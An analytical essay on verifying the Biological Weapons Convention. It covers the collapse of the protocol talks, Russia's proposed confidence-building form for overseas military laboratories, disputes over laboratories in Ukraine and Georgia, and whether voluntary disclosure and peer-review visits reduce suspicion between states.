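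Mahley argued mainly that the system would not catch violators. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of facilities relevant to the treaty, and perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would cover only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those. Because biotechnology was concentrated in rich countries, most visits would go to the states least likely to be making weapons. At a guilty site, inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful.

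Pearson and colleagues answer that the negotiators had meant to cover only the most relevant facilities. National surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities and Italy about 40. Both sides' figures are plausible, but they count different things, and a violator could use one of the many facilities that only the larger count includes. Pearson and colleagues also say that Mahley should have compared the protocol with what the treaty offers without it. That is a fair point, although a weak system could still do harm if governments trusted it too much.

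The visits to Russia suggest that Mahley was too pessimistic about inspecting guilty sites. Inspectors found incriminating evidence at several of them, even though the hosts had prepared. But defectors had told the inspectors where to look, and a team sent to a random site would not have had that help. The protocol's investigations could have made better use of such tips than its routine visits could.

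Mahley argued that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and so had the most to lose. If the protocol exempted some defensive work, violators could hide behind the exemptions, but if it covered everything, the risk to American secrets would be "truly unbearable". Pearson and colleagues reply that the text did not require any state to reveal its vulnerabilities, and that other states with biodefence programmes had accepted it. They add that American negotiators had themselves insisted on exempting smaller biodefence facilities from full declaration and visits. Some of the gaps the United States complained about were therefore ones it had asked for. Six weeks after Mahley made this case, the New York Times revealed the secret American projects, which strengthened suspicions about American motives.

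Mahley also said that visits could expose companies' production methods, or even the size of their markets. If a company shielded its equipment, a competitor or hostile government could suggest it had something to hide. Kelly's experience partly supports this, since he found that hosts who abused managed access created new suspicion. But the trial inspections and the Liverpool visit show that well-prepared companies could handle such visits. Kelly names the industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits as one factor in the American decision.

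Some Americans thought the protocol was worth having despite its faults. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing two weeks before Mahley's statement, James Leonard, the former treaty negotiator, said that completing the protocol would improve American security. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, Tóth had been generous to Washington on every point that Washington considered critical.

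### What other governments wanted

An official close to the talks, quoted by Whitehair and Brugger, said the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the protocol. The others may have risked little by supporting it, because press reports had indicated since April that Washington would reject the text.

Some of the negotiating states had been trying to weaken the protocol. Ward writes that Russia wanted fixed definitions and permitted quantities of pathogens, which could have protected a weapons programme that stayed within the limits. Russia first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, should authorise challenge investigations. Later it proposed barring evidence from defectors, the kind of evidence that had exposed the Soviet programme. Russia and China opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to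 refuse an investigation on grounds of national security.

Other demands were about trade. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace national export controls on biological equipment with common rules that an expert panel could enforce. They said the existing controls discriminated against developing countries and violated Article X. Western governments feared they would have to either sell equipment to suspected violators or reveal intelligence to justify refusing. In May 2001, China, Pakistan and Iran were among the states that asked the group to set Tóth's text aside and return to the older draft.

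Ward concludes that the talks would have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Ward and Powell both had a decision or a delegation to defend, and Harris had her own record to defend. Nobody can know what Russia, China and Iran would have done if the United States had accepted the text, because after Mahley's statement they did not have to choose.

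Rissanen (2002) notes in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that China, Iran, Pakistan and others that had resisted Tóth's text in the spring were among the keenest to resume negotiations that November. At that month's conference, the American official John Bolton publicly accused six states of running secret weapons programmes. Less than two hours before the scheduled close, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that few states had expected Washington to reject the negotiations as well as the draft.

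### How much blame falls on reciprocity and universality

Concealment did the most damage to the exchange with Russia. Soviet hosts were already hiding evidence in January 1991, before they had made any return visits. Iraq also deceived inspectors, though it had no right to inspect anyone in return, so one-way visits to Russia would probably have met the same concealment. Reciprocity did, however, give Russia a respectable reason to limit the number of sites, and it put the burden of a bargain between governments on private companies. By the mid-1990s Western leaders also had other business with Moscow and put less pressure on it, for reasons that had little to do with how the visits were arranged.

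The protocol would have been weak at detecting violations mainly because a weapons programme is hard to tell from ordinary research, a difficulty that inspectors with a list of suspect states would also face. Because the protocol applied to all members equally, routine visits would have gone mostly to states that few people suspected. Pearson and colleagues defend this as necessary for agreement, since they see no prospect of a system that treats members unequally. The negotiations also required consensus among all participants, so suspected violators could help write the rules and others could hold out for trade concessions.

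The American rejection owed more to domestic interests than to any objection to equal rules. Ward describes a government divided from 1995 to 2000 over how far the protocol should go. The new administration that followed had less interest in the project. In late 2001 the United States offered alternatives that were mostly general measures, such as national criminal laws and codes of conduct for scientists. It also proposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, but not of suspect facilities, which the European Union wanted to include. If the main American complaint had been that the protocol was weak at detecting violations, the United States would have had reason to ask for stronger inspections. Its proposals suggest that it cared more about keeping foreign inspectors out of American laboratories.

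Russia made a similar choice in 2014, when it proposed new talks on a binding agreement under the old mandate but left out both routine and challenge inspections, citing political realities. It received 28 replies to a questionnaire about the idea, and only three were negative. The Trench's *Days of Future Past* notes that the omission avoided an American refusal, but questions whether Russia's own agencies would have accepted intrusive inspections.

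## Whether a rule worded for all states can still be aimed at one

Since leaving inspections out of its 2014 proposal, Russia has also pressed to add a form to the annual CBM reports, a smaller change that would need no inspectors. Every BWC member would have to use the form to declare its military-linked biological work in other countries. The United States would probably have far more to declare than any other member, and Russian diplomats have often promoted the form alongside complaints about American laboratories. General wording can in this way hide the fact that a rule is aimed at one state. Conversely, a government's accusation against a named rival sometimes contains a question that every state could fairly be asked to answer.

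### Five years of one proposal

China and Russia proposed this together in October 2021. In their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), they said that the United States had more than 200 biological laboratories abroad, but they did not list them. They first demanded more disclosure from Washington and its allies, and only then suggested that all members report their overseas military work on the CBM forms. The Chinese diplomat Geng Shuang read the statement to a UN arms control committee, according to Lo in *China, Russia ask UN to check biological warfare strength of US*.

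Fourteen months later Russia made the same proposal without naming the United States. The Russian Federation's *Proposals to Improve Biological Security and Enhance Confidence-Building Measures* (2022), a working paper for that December's review conference, proposes a form entitled "Biological defence research and development conducted outside the national territory". The paper still makes the accusation, in a list of seven threats to biological security. Three of the seven concern foreign laboratories, which are listed alongside COVID-19 and African swine fever. One entry associates such laboratories with worsening disease in the surrounding areas, but the paper offers no evidence for this.

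Russia reintroduced the form at the working group in December 2023. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's report *Working Group discussions on confidence-building and transparency* (2023) records that speakers kept referring to Ukraine, which led to many points of order and rights of reply. Russia circulated a further paper in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the working group in August 2025, this time without naming a country, that military biological work abroad was a particular risk and that the states doing it reported none of it.

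Other delegations at that session were open to changing the forms, though they did not endorse Russia's changes. Britain said it could favour expanding Form A, and Switzerland wanted members to examine every form and consider new ones. Iran, which has since agreed to work more closely with Russia on the treaty, opposed a new process for updates. It said updating already happened automatically, although members had last changed the forms 14 years earlier.

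The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) recommended that the next review conference start a review of all the CBMs, which members would repeat every five years. The review would cover "the proposals already made" as well as new ones. CBW Events reports that at the August 2026 session, Russia pressed for wording to ensure that members considered existing proposals such as its own. Peru, which was mediating, had to balance these proposals against the voluntary transparency exercises that other states wanted, such as visits to one another's laboratories.

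On the last morning, Peru offered a compromise that referred to one CBM proposal. Peru's delegate did not say whose proposal it was, but it was probably Russia's. The United States and Iran both asked for more time, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia also hesitated in the afternoon because its small delegation could not follow every informal group. It soon dropped its reservation, and members provisionally approved the paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. If they adopt the whole report this December, they will probably still have to negotiate the form itself at or after the review conference.

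### What the form would add

The current forms, set out in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012), already cover some overseas work because they include biodefence programmes under a state's "jurisdiction or control anywhere". The state must also summarise its contractors' work and supply a diagram that includes the individual facilities taking part, and the instructions do not exclude foreign contractors. Depending on how broadly a government reads the forms, it could disclose a good deal about laboratories it pays for abroad or report only a single total.

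Russia's form would leave less room for the narrow reading, but how much less depends on the form's title. By August 2025, Russia had replaced the title's reference to biodefence with one to "Military Medical Biological Activities" that members carry out in other countries. The table compares what the two titles would cover if members applied them literally.

| Work abroad | Form A now | 2022 title | 2025 title |
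|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence laboratory on a state's own overseas base | Covered, if substantial | Covered | Covered |
| Biodefence project in a foreign-owned laboratory, with defence ministry money | Perhaps only in the contractor total | Covered | Disputable |
| Army doctors studying malaria with a host government | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Biodefence project in a foreign-owned laboratory, with health ministry money | Perhaps only in the contractor total | Covered | Probably not covered |

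The newer title would cover a lot of ordinary army medicine. It might also miss the laboratories that Russia complains about most, because a government that only pays for a foreign laboratory could say that the host carries out the work. The 2022 title avoids that problem, but the funder could describe the same project as disease surveillance instead of biodefence.

A workable form would have to close both loopholes. It could cover any laboratory abroad that a state's defence ministry runs, staffs or funds to work with dangerous pathogens, along with any biodefence project abroad, whichever ministry pays. It would also need a plainer heading, because a veterinary laboratory that accepted a foreign grant to track animal disease would have good reason to object to appearing on a list of military activities.

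### Whether an uneven burden makes a bad rule

The American entry on such a form could run to many pages, while Kiribati would presumably tick "nothing to declare". That alone does not make the rule unfair. Germany already has far more to enter on Form A than New Zealand does, because Germany has a biodefence programme. If American officials object to the new form's length, Russia can reply that the length would depend on how many foreign laboratories the United States chooses to fund.

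A better objection is that Russia has proposed more disclosure about a kind of laboratory that its rival has in large numbers, and none about the kind that others accuse Russia of hiding. Russian diplomats could point out that Form A already covers military laboratories at home, but the U.S. State Department says that Russia has never used it to disclose a defence ministry site. Russia's delegate, however, said in August 2025 that his country had reported every year since 1987 and volunteered more than the forms require. Any member government can check both claims against the Russian reports.

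In the game with two laboratories, each state lost something by disclosing. But under the form Russia proposed, a state with few laboratories abroad would lose almost nothing and learn a great deal about its rival. Other governments therefore cannot infer from the proposal that Russia is willing to be open itself.

Members could widen the proposal by adopting the overseas form and also requiring each state to name every biological laboratory that its defence ministry runs or funds at home, however small the laboratory's share of the biodefence programme. The United States would then have to list its foreign grants and Russia would have to list Sergiev Posad-6, so each would get an answer it has publicly asked for. If Russia rejected the wider version, other members would have good evidence that it had wanted disclosure only from the other side. An American refusal would be just as awkward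 for Washington.

Disclosures about laboratories abroad would also be easier to check, which Russia's papers do not mention. Two governments know about each of these laboratories, whereas military laboratories at home rarely have a second government that could report on them. If the funder and the host both reported on the same laboratory, readers could compare their entries and ask about any mismatch.

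The possible harm to hosts is a more serious objection. Restricted filing would keep a laboratory's address from the public but not from other member governments, which for Ukraine would include Russia, its invader. A sensible rule would let a host at war withhold locations until the fighting ended. Some hosts might also turn down useful grants to avoid appearing on the form. These are reasons to draft the rule carefully. Both these concerns and the case for closing the gap would apply equally if Switzerland had proposed the rule.

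### Belarus and the Lithuanian biotechnology park

Belarus made a more openly targeted demand at the August 2025 session. Its delegate argued that neighbours especially needed to know about one another's advanced biological laboratories. He asked Lithuania to provide information through the CBMs about Biocity, a large biotechnology park due to start operating that year. He did not allege that the Lithuanian military was involved, and a rule on military-linked laboratories would not cover the park unless it took defence money.

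A neighbour can reasonably be curious about a new high-containment site, but Belarus would learn little about Lithuania's Biocity from the CBMs. Lithuania would have to name the site only in special cases, such as if it had maximum containment, did substantial biodefence work or produced human vaccines. Otherwise, Lithuania could fill in every form correctly without mentioning it.

Belarus could turn its complaint into a general rule by proposing that every state notify its neighbours of new level 3 laboratories near their borders. Belarus would then owe the same notice to Lithuania, Poland, Latvia, Ukraine and Russia. Such a rule could not include the assurance about dual-use work that Belarus actually asked for. No state could give that assurance, so Belarus could reject any answer it received.

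### Three claims about laboratories in Ukraine

The dispute over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine has influenced how governments view Russia's proposal more than any other dispute has. Russia's claims about money, pathogens and weapons each need different evidence. Contracts and budgets can show that the Pentagon paid for work in a laboratory, and an inventory can show that the laboratory kept dangerous organisms. To show that it was developing weapons, an accuser needs evidence of that purpose, or of agents in types and quantities that peaceful work cannot justify. Neither a contract nor a normal inventory provides such evidence.

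In its 2022 working paper, Russia objects to foreign laboratories that military agencies fund, to the collection of dangerous strains and their removal to other countries, and to dual-use research that "may result in the creation of components for biological weapons". The last objection could also be made to dual-use research in Russia.

No one disputes that American programmes have funded biological centres across the former Soviet Union since the 1990s. The US government has presented the Ukrainian projects as help with public health and keeping pathogens secure. Dangerous organisms in these laboratories would also be unsurprising, since laboratories that diagnose a disease commonly keep samples of it. The United States and Ukraine deny that any of the laboratories worked on weapons. Their denials prove little, but the accuser bears the burden of proof, and evidence of funding and samples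 does not meet it.

In 2022 Russia said the two governments had not answered its questions privately, and it called for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that this was only the second such request in the treaty's history. Cuba made the first in 1997, alleging that an American plane had released insect pests over the island. Both times, a government used a procedure open to every member to accuse the United States. The later case was more serious because Russia and the United States are both depositaries, which keep the treaty's official texts, and both have a veto in the Security Council.

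The meeting opened on 26 August under a Hungarian chairman, György Molnár, and continued in early September. Russia's written submission, *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations*, said that Russia had long been concerned about "military-biological activities" in Ukraine that the Pentagon assisted. Calling the work military and biological because of who helped pay for it makes a claim about funding sound like a claim about weapons. Questions about the funding alone would have been much harder to dismiss. Russia could have asked which laboratories the Pentagon supported, with how much money and for what work, and any state could fairly ask the same of any other.

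The consultations did not satisfy Russia, which pursued a complaint in the Security Council under Article VI. The Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation. The vote is poor evidence about the laboratories either way, because governments were also deciding whether to trust an accuser that had invaded one of the countries it was accusing, and the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

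An overseas-laboratory form might have narrowed the dispute. If the United States and Ukraine had both reported on these laboratories every year, the answers about funding would have been on file before the war, and other members could have concentrated on Russia's claims about pathogens and weapons. The form would probably not have prevented the accusation, because by 2022 Russia also had a war to justify and could just as easily have found fault with a complete report.

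### Fort Detrick and Wuhan

Chinese officials have called for the United States to open Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland, and American officials have called for access to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Lo reports that each government had suggested that the coronavirus was linked to the other's biological weapons research, that each denied the claim about its own research, and that scientists largely rejected the idea. People still dispute the separate possibility of an accident in civilian research.

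The two demands have different grounds, though they look similar. Fort Detrick has the clearer military link, since it belongs to the army and once housed part of the American weapons programme. China would have had a fair case for asking about it in a discussion of biodefence. But Fort Detrick was a weak explanation for COVID-19, because the disease was first detected on another continent.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology is civilian, so a rule on military-linked laboratories would cover only work there that the Chinese armed forces funded or staffed. But the institute studied coronaviruses in the city where doctors first noticed the COVID-19 outbreak. That is a good reason to ask which viruses it held and whether anyone there had fallen ill, though neither question implies a weapons programme.

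A general rule could cover both sites without naming either, and part of one already exists. Both sites have maximum containment laboratories, so each government should name its own on Form A. The instructions for Form B encourage a state with an unusual outbreak to invite foreign experts to help, and encourage the states invited to respond favourably. Members could strengthen this by asking any state with an unexplained outbreak near a high-containment laboratory to share that laboratory's records promptly. This would have applied to China in early 2020, and would apply to the United States if a new disease appeared in Maryland.

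Neither government has shown much interest in that kind of rule. It would have given American officials the information they wanted most, but also committed them to opening records at home after some future outbreak. It would have given China no access to Fort Detrick. An exchange of visits would seem more even, but visitors arriving years later could learn little about what either laboratory held in 2019 unless the hosts also produced their records.

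### The American release of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, lent unexpected support to Russia's complaint. She released material that her office said showed "longstanding" US government funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. According to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*, her office said that the laboratories did research on pathogens, some of them dangerous. In describing the funding and research, it did not allege that anyone was making weapons.

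The published evidence supported less than the announcement claimed. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for the Irish news site The Journal, followed the link from Gabbard's press release to the declassified file. The file did not mention 120 laboratories or 30 countries. It also did not mention American funding or gain-of-function research, although Gabbard had presented the release as support for President Trump's order against funding such research abroad.

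The file did not substantiate the count, although American agencies have openly supported foreign laboratories for decades. The figure of 120 also does not confirm the "over 200" in the Chinese and Russian statement of 2021. China and Russia described American laboratories that the United States had deployed abroad, whereas Gabbard referred to laboratories that had received American money. Her total could include a Ukrainian veterinary institute that had an American grant but belonged entirely to Ukraine.

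Gabbard described the funding as past and tied the release to a policy of the president she served, so the natural reading is that she was criticising earlier American administrations. But a foreign ministry can quote the headline without that context, and Moscow had been making the broader charge for years. In August 2026 Russia again urged the working group to consider its overseas form. The following month its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the military biological activity of a number of countries raised questions and that members should strengthen the treaty, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Лавров* (2026). Russia could have said this without Gabbard's figure, but the figure makes it harder for American diplomats to dismiss questions about overseas laboratories as Russian propaganda.

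The release also weakens one American argument against the form. A government that has announced how many foreign laboratories it funded, and in how many countries, cannot easily claim that the subject is too sensitive to report. It could still protect particular sites. But the announcement was close to useless as a public account, because readers could not check the total. A Form A facility sheet for each laboratory would have given them details to raise with the host government.

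### How to tell a general demand from a pretext

Governments seldom admit to a pretext, so others have to judge them by their conduct. The most practical check is whether the state proposing a rule already discloses what it wants others to disclose. Russia could complete its own form without waiting for a consensus. It says it already adds voluntary information to its reports, and it could add a list of its military medical work abroad, or a statement that it has none. The same check applies to a demand for access to Wuhan. The American government would be in a much stronger position to ask China for laboratory records if it published the equivalent records for its own high-containment laboratories.

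The comparison has to be with the proposer's most sensitive laboratories, or it is too easy to satisfy. A Russian statement that it had no laboratories abroad would be welcome, but Russia would give up little by making it. A full entry for the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute on the existing Form A would be far more convincing, since Russia would be revealing the kind of information it expects the United States to reveal.

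How a proposing state handles visits is a second kind of evidence. An accuser that wants the truth about a foreign laboratory should accept a reasonable invitation to see it, such as Georgia's invitation to foreign experts to visit its American-funded Lugar Center. It should also be ready to receive visitors at a comparable site of its own. Russia called for an "effective verification mechanism" in 2021 and 2022, but it kept its defence ministry laboratories closed throughout the exchanges of the 1990s. The United States supports voluntary measures but rejected the protocol that would have sent inspectors to its biodefence sites. A state that refuses visits puts its own secrecy above the rule it is proposing, but the Iraqi case showed that a refusal does not prove it is hiding a weapon.

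It is harder to know whether a government would still support the rule if its rival complied. Other members can get some idea by asking the government to write down, before any disclosure, what answer would satisfy it. If Russia said that it wanted the name, funder, purpose and organisms of every American-supported laboratory, and the United States supplied them, everyone could see whether Russia acknowledged the answer or made a new demand. Belarus would fail this test at the outset because it sets a condition that Lithuania cannot meet. American officials also fail it when they criticise China's reports without saying what a satisfactory one would contain.

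They can also check whether the proposer holds its allies to the same rule. The foreign ministers of China and Russia promised in 2021 to consider proposals in a "non-discriminatory manner". If Russia wants a general rule, it should want China to declare its overseas work on the form as much as it wants the United States to, and it should object when an ally leaves the page blank.

These checks are for judging the accuser, and a government can fail all of them while proposing a rule worth having. Once members adopted the overseas form, Russia would have to complete it every year, whatever its reasons for suggesting it and however its quarrel with Washington changed. A failed check should make other governments more sceptical of what Russia says about particular laboratories and more careful about definitions that might exempt Russia's own laboratories, but it is a poor reason to leave the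 gap in the forms open. Russia could be the first to complete the form it proposed, by attaching a copy to its next report, due on 15 April 2027.

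## Whether disclosure reduces suspicion, and what it costs

If Russia does attach such a form to its next report, few foreign officials may read it. A universal rule, a demand on one state and an exchange between rivals all work only if accounts of laboratories change what other people believe. There is little direct evidence that such accounts change beliefs, and some evidence that many go unread.

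### Who reads the annual reports

In late 2024 the treaty's support unit polled about 60 national contact points, who usually prepare their countries' reports, at a workshop in Geneva. Only 7 per cent, or about four people, said they regularly looked at other countries' reports. Another 34 per cent sometimes did, 30 per cent hardly did and 29 per cent never did, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025).

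The sample was small, and a third of the workshop's roughly 90 participants did not answer. Feakes, the unit's head, cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Officials who travel to a workshop on the treaty are probably more interested in it than most, so the true share of readers may be even lower. But intelligence analysts may have the most reason to study foreign laboratories, and the unit did not poll them. Registrations on the website that holds the reports provide a rough check. By August 2025, users from 126 member states had registered, so about a third of members apparently had nobody who could open a restricted report there.

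In the same poll, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports together, so officials may lack time or expertise more than interest. The study of confidence-building measures (CBMs) by Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University supports this explanation. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. They sorted the answers under 73 headings and counted how often each subject came up.

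The interviewees said that governments read the reports selectively, and might pick out those from neighbours, states with similar programmes or states they already suspected. States file in any of six languages, which makes the reports harder to read. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating them by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's budget. A reader who finds something odd has no routine way to ask about it, and only a few delegations had raised questions privately with the state concerned. Several interviewees wanted a friendlier and less official procedure than a consultation under Article V.

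Interviewees generally thought the reports did some good, but many worried about false or missing information. They also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that couldn't be found elsewhere. The researchers were more critical, writing that the reports "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance.

The study probably overstates how much governments value the reports, since 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that report regularly. Eleven states declined to take part. The published list of participants includes nobody from Russia, China or Iran, although three delegates asked to be left off it. More fundamentally, the researchers collected opinions about the reports, and neither they nor the support unit tested whether people who read an account of a laboratory trusted it more afterwards.

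### Visits in France and Germany

Visits are easier to assess, because hosts usually record who came and what the visitors concluded. In 2011 France proposed peer reviews, in which a BWC member invites others to examine part of how it carries out the treaty. France took the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) examines all six reviews held between 2013 and 2022.

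France hosted the first exercise in December 2013. Experts came from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, but not Russia. They heard presentations on biosafety, export controls and training, then visited an emergency response unit at the Pasteur Institute and an animal health laboratory. The visitors agreed that the exercise had strengthened confidence between the participants, though some doubted its wider value and said they would prefer formal verification. Both laboratories were civilian, so the visit showed little about how such an exercise would work at a military one.

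Germany's review in August 2016 was more demanding. Germany opened the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, a military laboratory whose annual report the United Nations uses as a model, to 20 government representatives. They came from countries including Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. None came from Russia, China or Iran, but this does not show that those countries refused, because Germany had only 20 places and wanted a regional balance.

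*Increasing transparency in biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) describes the visit, which Lentzos joined as an independent observer from King's College London. The visitors toured about 60 rooms, and when they found a storeroom locked, staff fetched the keys. Two specialists entered the biosafety level 3 laboratory. The visitors could read classified papers up to the "restricted" level and glance at laboratory notebooks. The hosts also told them how many level 3 strains the institute held, which Form A does not require. However, several rooms were closed because of asbestos, and one team never received the safety incident reports it requested.

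The visiting experts concluded that all the institute's activities were for permitted purposes. One pointed out that someone could misuse the types of pathogen it held, but others replied that they had seen no sign of a weapon or delivery system. The leader of one team would not write "full compliance" because they had not seen everything, and she reminded her colleagues that the visit was not an inspection. Guests may hesitate to press a friendly host, and the experts never used their right to hold formal interviews or request photographs.

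The visits that France and Germany hosted may have reassured the people who came. But neither country was trying to answer a particular accusation, so the visits cannot show whether openness would silence an accuser.

### Georgia's Lugar Center

The November 2018 visit to the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia, was a better test, because Russia had been accusing the laboratory for years. The United States helped to build the centre, a public health laboratory that Georgia now owns and runs. Part of its work was military-linked, because the US Army's Walter Reed research institute has a unit there, which had nine American military staff at the time of the visit. In July 2013 a senior Russian official, Gennady Onishchenko, said that the centre had "a powerful offensive potential" and violated the treaty, according to the Georgian news site Civil.ge.

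Georgia invited every BWC member. Seventeen states sent experts or diplomats, including Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mali and the United States. The European Union's diplomatic service, the treaty's support unit and King's College London each sent an observer. Russia declined, according to a US embassy statement reported by Agenda.ge. China did not take part either.

*Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) describes a much more political visit than the one in Munich. The hosts opened the first briefing to the press, and more than a dozen journalists came, including a Russian television crew. Several visitors declined interviews because their governments had not authorised them to speak. Georgia's deputy foreign minister told the room that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda".

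Once the journalists had left, the visitors saw every level 2 laboratory, the American unit, the warehouses, the incinerator and the roof. Four specialists spent three hours in the level 3 laboratory. Staff answered questions and produced safety and training records and committee minutes. The visitors could not bring cameras, and they did not list sampling among their methods.

In their report, annexed to Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), the visitors wrote that they "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". They had no real disagreements, but they took nearly three hours to settle 11 paragraphs because they knew governments would use the text politically. The report describes what they saw over two days and does not certify what the laboratory had done before or would do later.

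Russia may have dismissed the exercise before it took place. On 10 October 2018, five weeks before the visit, it complained in a diplomatic note that a peer review had created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". Espona does not name the review, but the date suggests it was Georgia's. Russia, China and three Western states commented on the visit at a public event that December. Lentzos lists the points raised without attributing them to particular countries, including whether visitors should take samples and whether the lack of a robust method left room for politically motivated conclusions.

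Russia continued to make accusations after the 2018 visit to the Lugar Center. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, thought that Russian claims of this kind had probably peaked in 2018, so there may have been a lull after the visit. But its analysis summarised only about 20 examples, a small fraction of the total. On 26 May 2020 the Russian foreign ministry said that the Lugar Center's compliance with the treaty "raises questions", according to Caucasus Watch's *Russia expresses concerns over Lugar Center*. Russia also said that the 2018 visit had not been a comprehensive check, Agenda.ge reported.

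Each government then proposed a visit on terms the other would not accept. Georgia offered another multinational review with Russian experts on the team but refused a visit by Russia alone, according to Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*. Russia wanted a bilateral visit without international organisations, Agenda.ge reported. A Russian senator complained that Moscow had asked for access in June 2019 and never received a clear answer, according to TASS.

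Russia's criticism of the method had some merit, because Georgia chose the laboratory and the dates, gave almost four months' notice and escorted the visitors throughout. But Russia could have sent its own specialists to look for what the others might miss. Georgia also had good reason to want witnesses, since Russia occupies part of its territory and could have published any account it liked of a private visit.

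### What fuller accounts could give away

American officials' fear of exposing weak defences has some basis, because a list of the diseases a biodefence programme studies also indicates which ones it neglects. Terrorists or thieves could use the address of a pathogen store or the names of its staff. The German institute covered the nameplates on its doors during the visit, and many of the soldiers there had removed their names from their uniforms.

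Companies worry about their secrets, as Pfizer did in 1994, and could lose them through a facility sheet, a visitor's photograph or a sample. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025) proposes trial visits in which inspectors collect samples and data while protecting intellectual property. The Lugar Center is a poor guide to how well such protection would work, because it is a public laboratory and its American unit told visitors that it did no classified work and was free to publish its research.

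Truthful information can also be used to support false accusations. A government that lists a foreign laboratory, its American grant and the dangerous organisms it keeps gives a hostile broadcaster most of the material for an alarming story. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed feared that Russia's proposed form on overseas work would make legitimate cooperation look sinister, which could discourage poorer countries from accepting help. One interviewee was interested in the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of Russia's apparent motives.

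But accusers can use omissions just as easily. In its May 2020 statement, Russia complained that the United States had not explained its work at the Lugar Center in its CBM reports. Georgia had declared the centre in its own reports. A fuller American report might not have satisfied Russia, but it would have removed that complaint and given other governments something to compare with Georgia's.

Governments can also publish part of a report and restrict the rest. Belgium and the United States each filed a public and a restricted version in 2023, and several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they favoured partial restriction. Interviewees suspected that some governments withholding whole reports did not know the reports were restricted, or had chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it. They also noted that states routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information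 to other international bodies.

Sharing a report only among governments keeps it from terrorists and commercial competitors, but also from journalists and the state's own citizens. It offers almost no protection against rival member states, so a state that fears another government's army has to leave out the sensitive details. Restricting a report can also make it harder for friendly governments to use. When the support unit added automatic translation to its website, the tool worked only on public reports because it relied on outside software.

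Managed access during visits serves much the same purpose as redaction. At Munich, staff could close a room for reasons of security, safety, privacy or unpublished research, but they had to explain why and offer an alternative. This protects real secrets but leaves some doubt. The asbestos in Munich was an ordinary reason to close a room, and a dishonest host could have given the same reason.

### When an honest report looks like a false one

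Stiefel and colleagues distinguish a state's capacity for a weapons programme (its buildings, equipment and money) from its technical knowledge and its intent. Capacity is the easiest of the three for outsiders to observe and intent is the hardest, and a government may conceal illegal research by announcing a legitimate aim.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign laboratory is working on weapons, and then reads a report from its government that describes the work as vaccine research. The government would have filed that report whether or not it was true, so the official should still put the chance at 20 per cent.

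An inspection can change the official's estimate if innocent laboratories are more likely to pass. Suppose that inspectors would find nothing wrong at 95 per cent of defensive laboratories and at 50 per cent of weapons laboratories. A clean visit would reduce the official's estimate that the laboratory is a weapons laboratory from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent. A bad result would raise it to about 71 per cent, leaving a 29 per cent chance that the laboratory was innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single visit should seldom settle an argument in either direction.

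An invitation can be informative before anyone arrives, provided that hosting is riskier for a government with something to hide. Suppose a government gains 3 points by reassuring other states, loses 1 by hosting a visit, and loses 10 if it is caught with a weapons programme. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, an honest government gains 2 by inviting visitors. If p is the chance of being caught, a dishonest government can expect 3(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 2 − 13p, so it loses on average once p is above about 15 per cent. Above that level, only honest governments would invite visitors, so the invitation itself would be good evidence of honesty.

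Disclosure is not convincing just because it is expensive, since a thick report and a day of press briefings cost honest and dishonest governments about the same. Refusing to disclose would not prove guilt either, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed.

Voluntary visits probably have little chance of exposing a secret programme. A government could invite foreigners to a different laboratory, or use the months of notice to clear out the one it wants to hide, as Soviet officials did before the 1991 visits. Hosts could make their invitations more convincing by letting visitors choose from all the country's declared sites at a few days' notice. They could also let visitors take samples, though a laboratory doing legitimate work on dangerous organisms would also contain traces of them.

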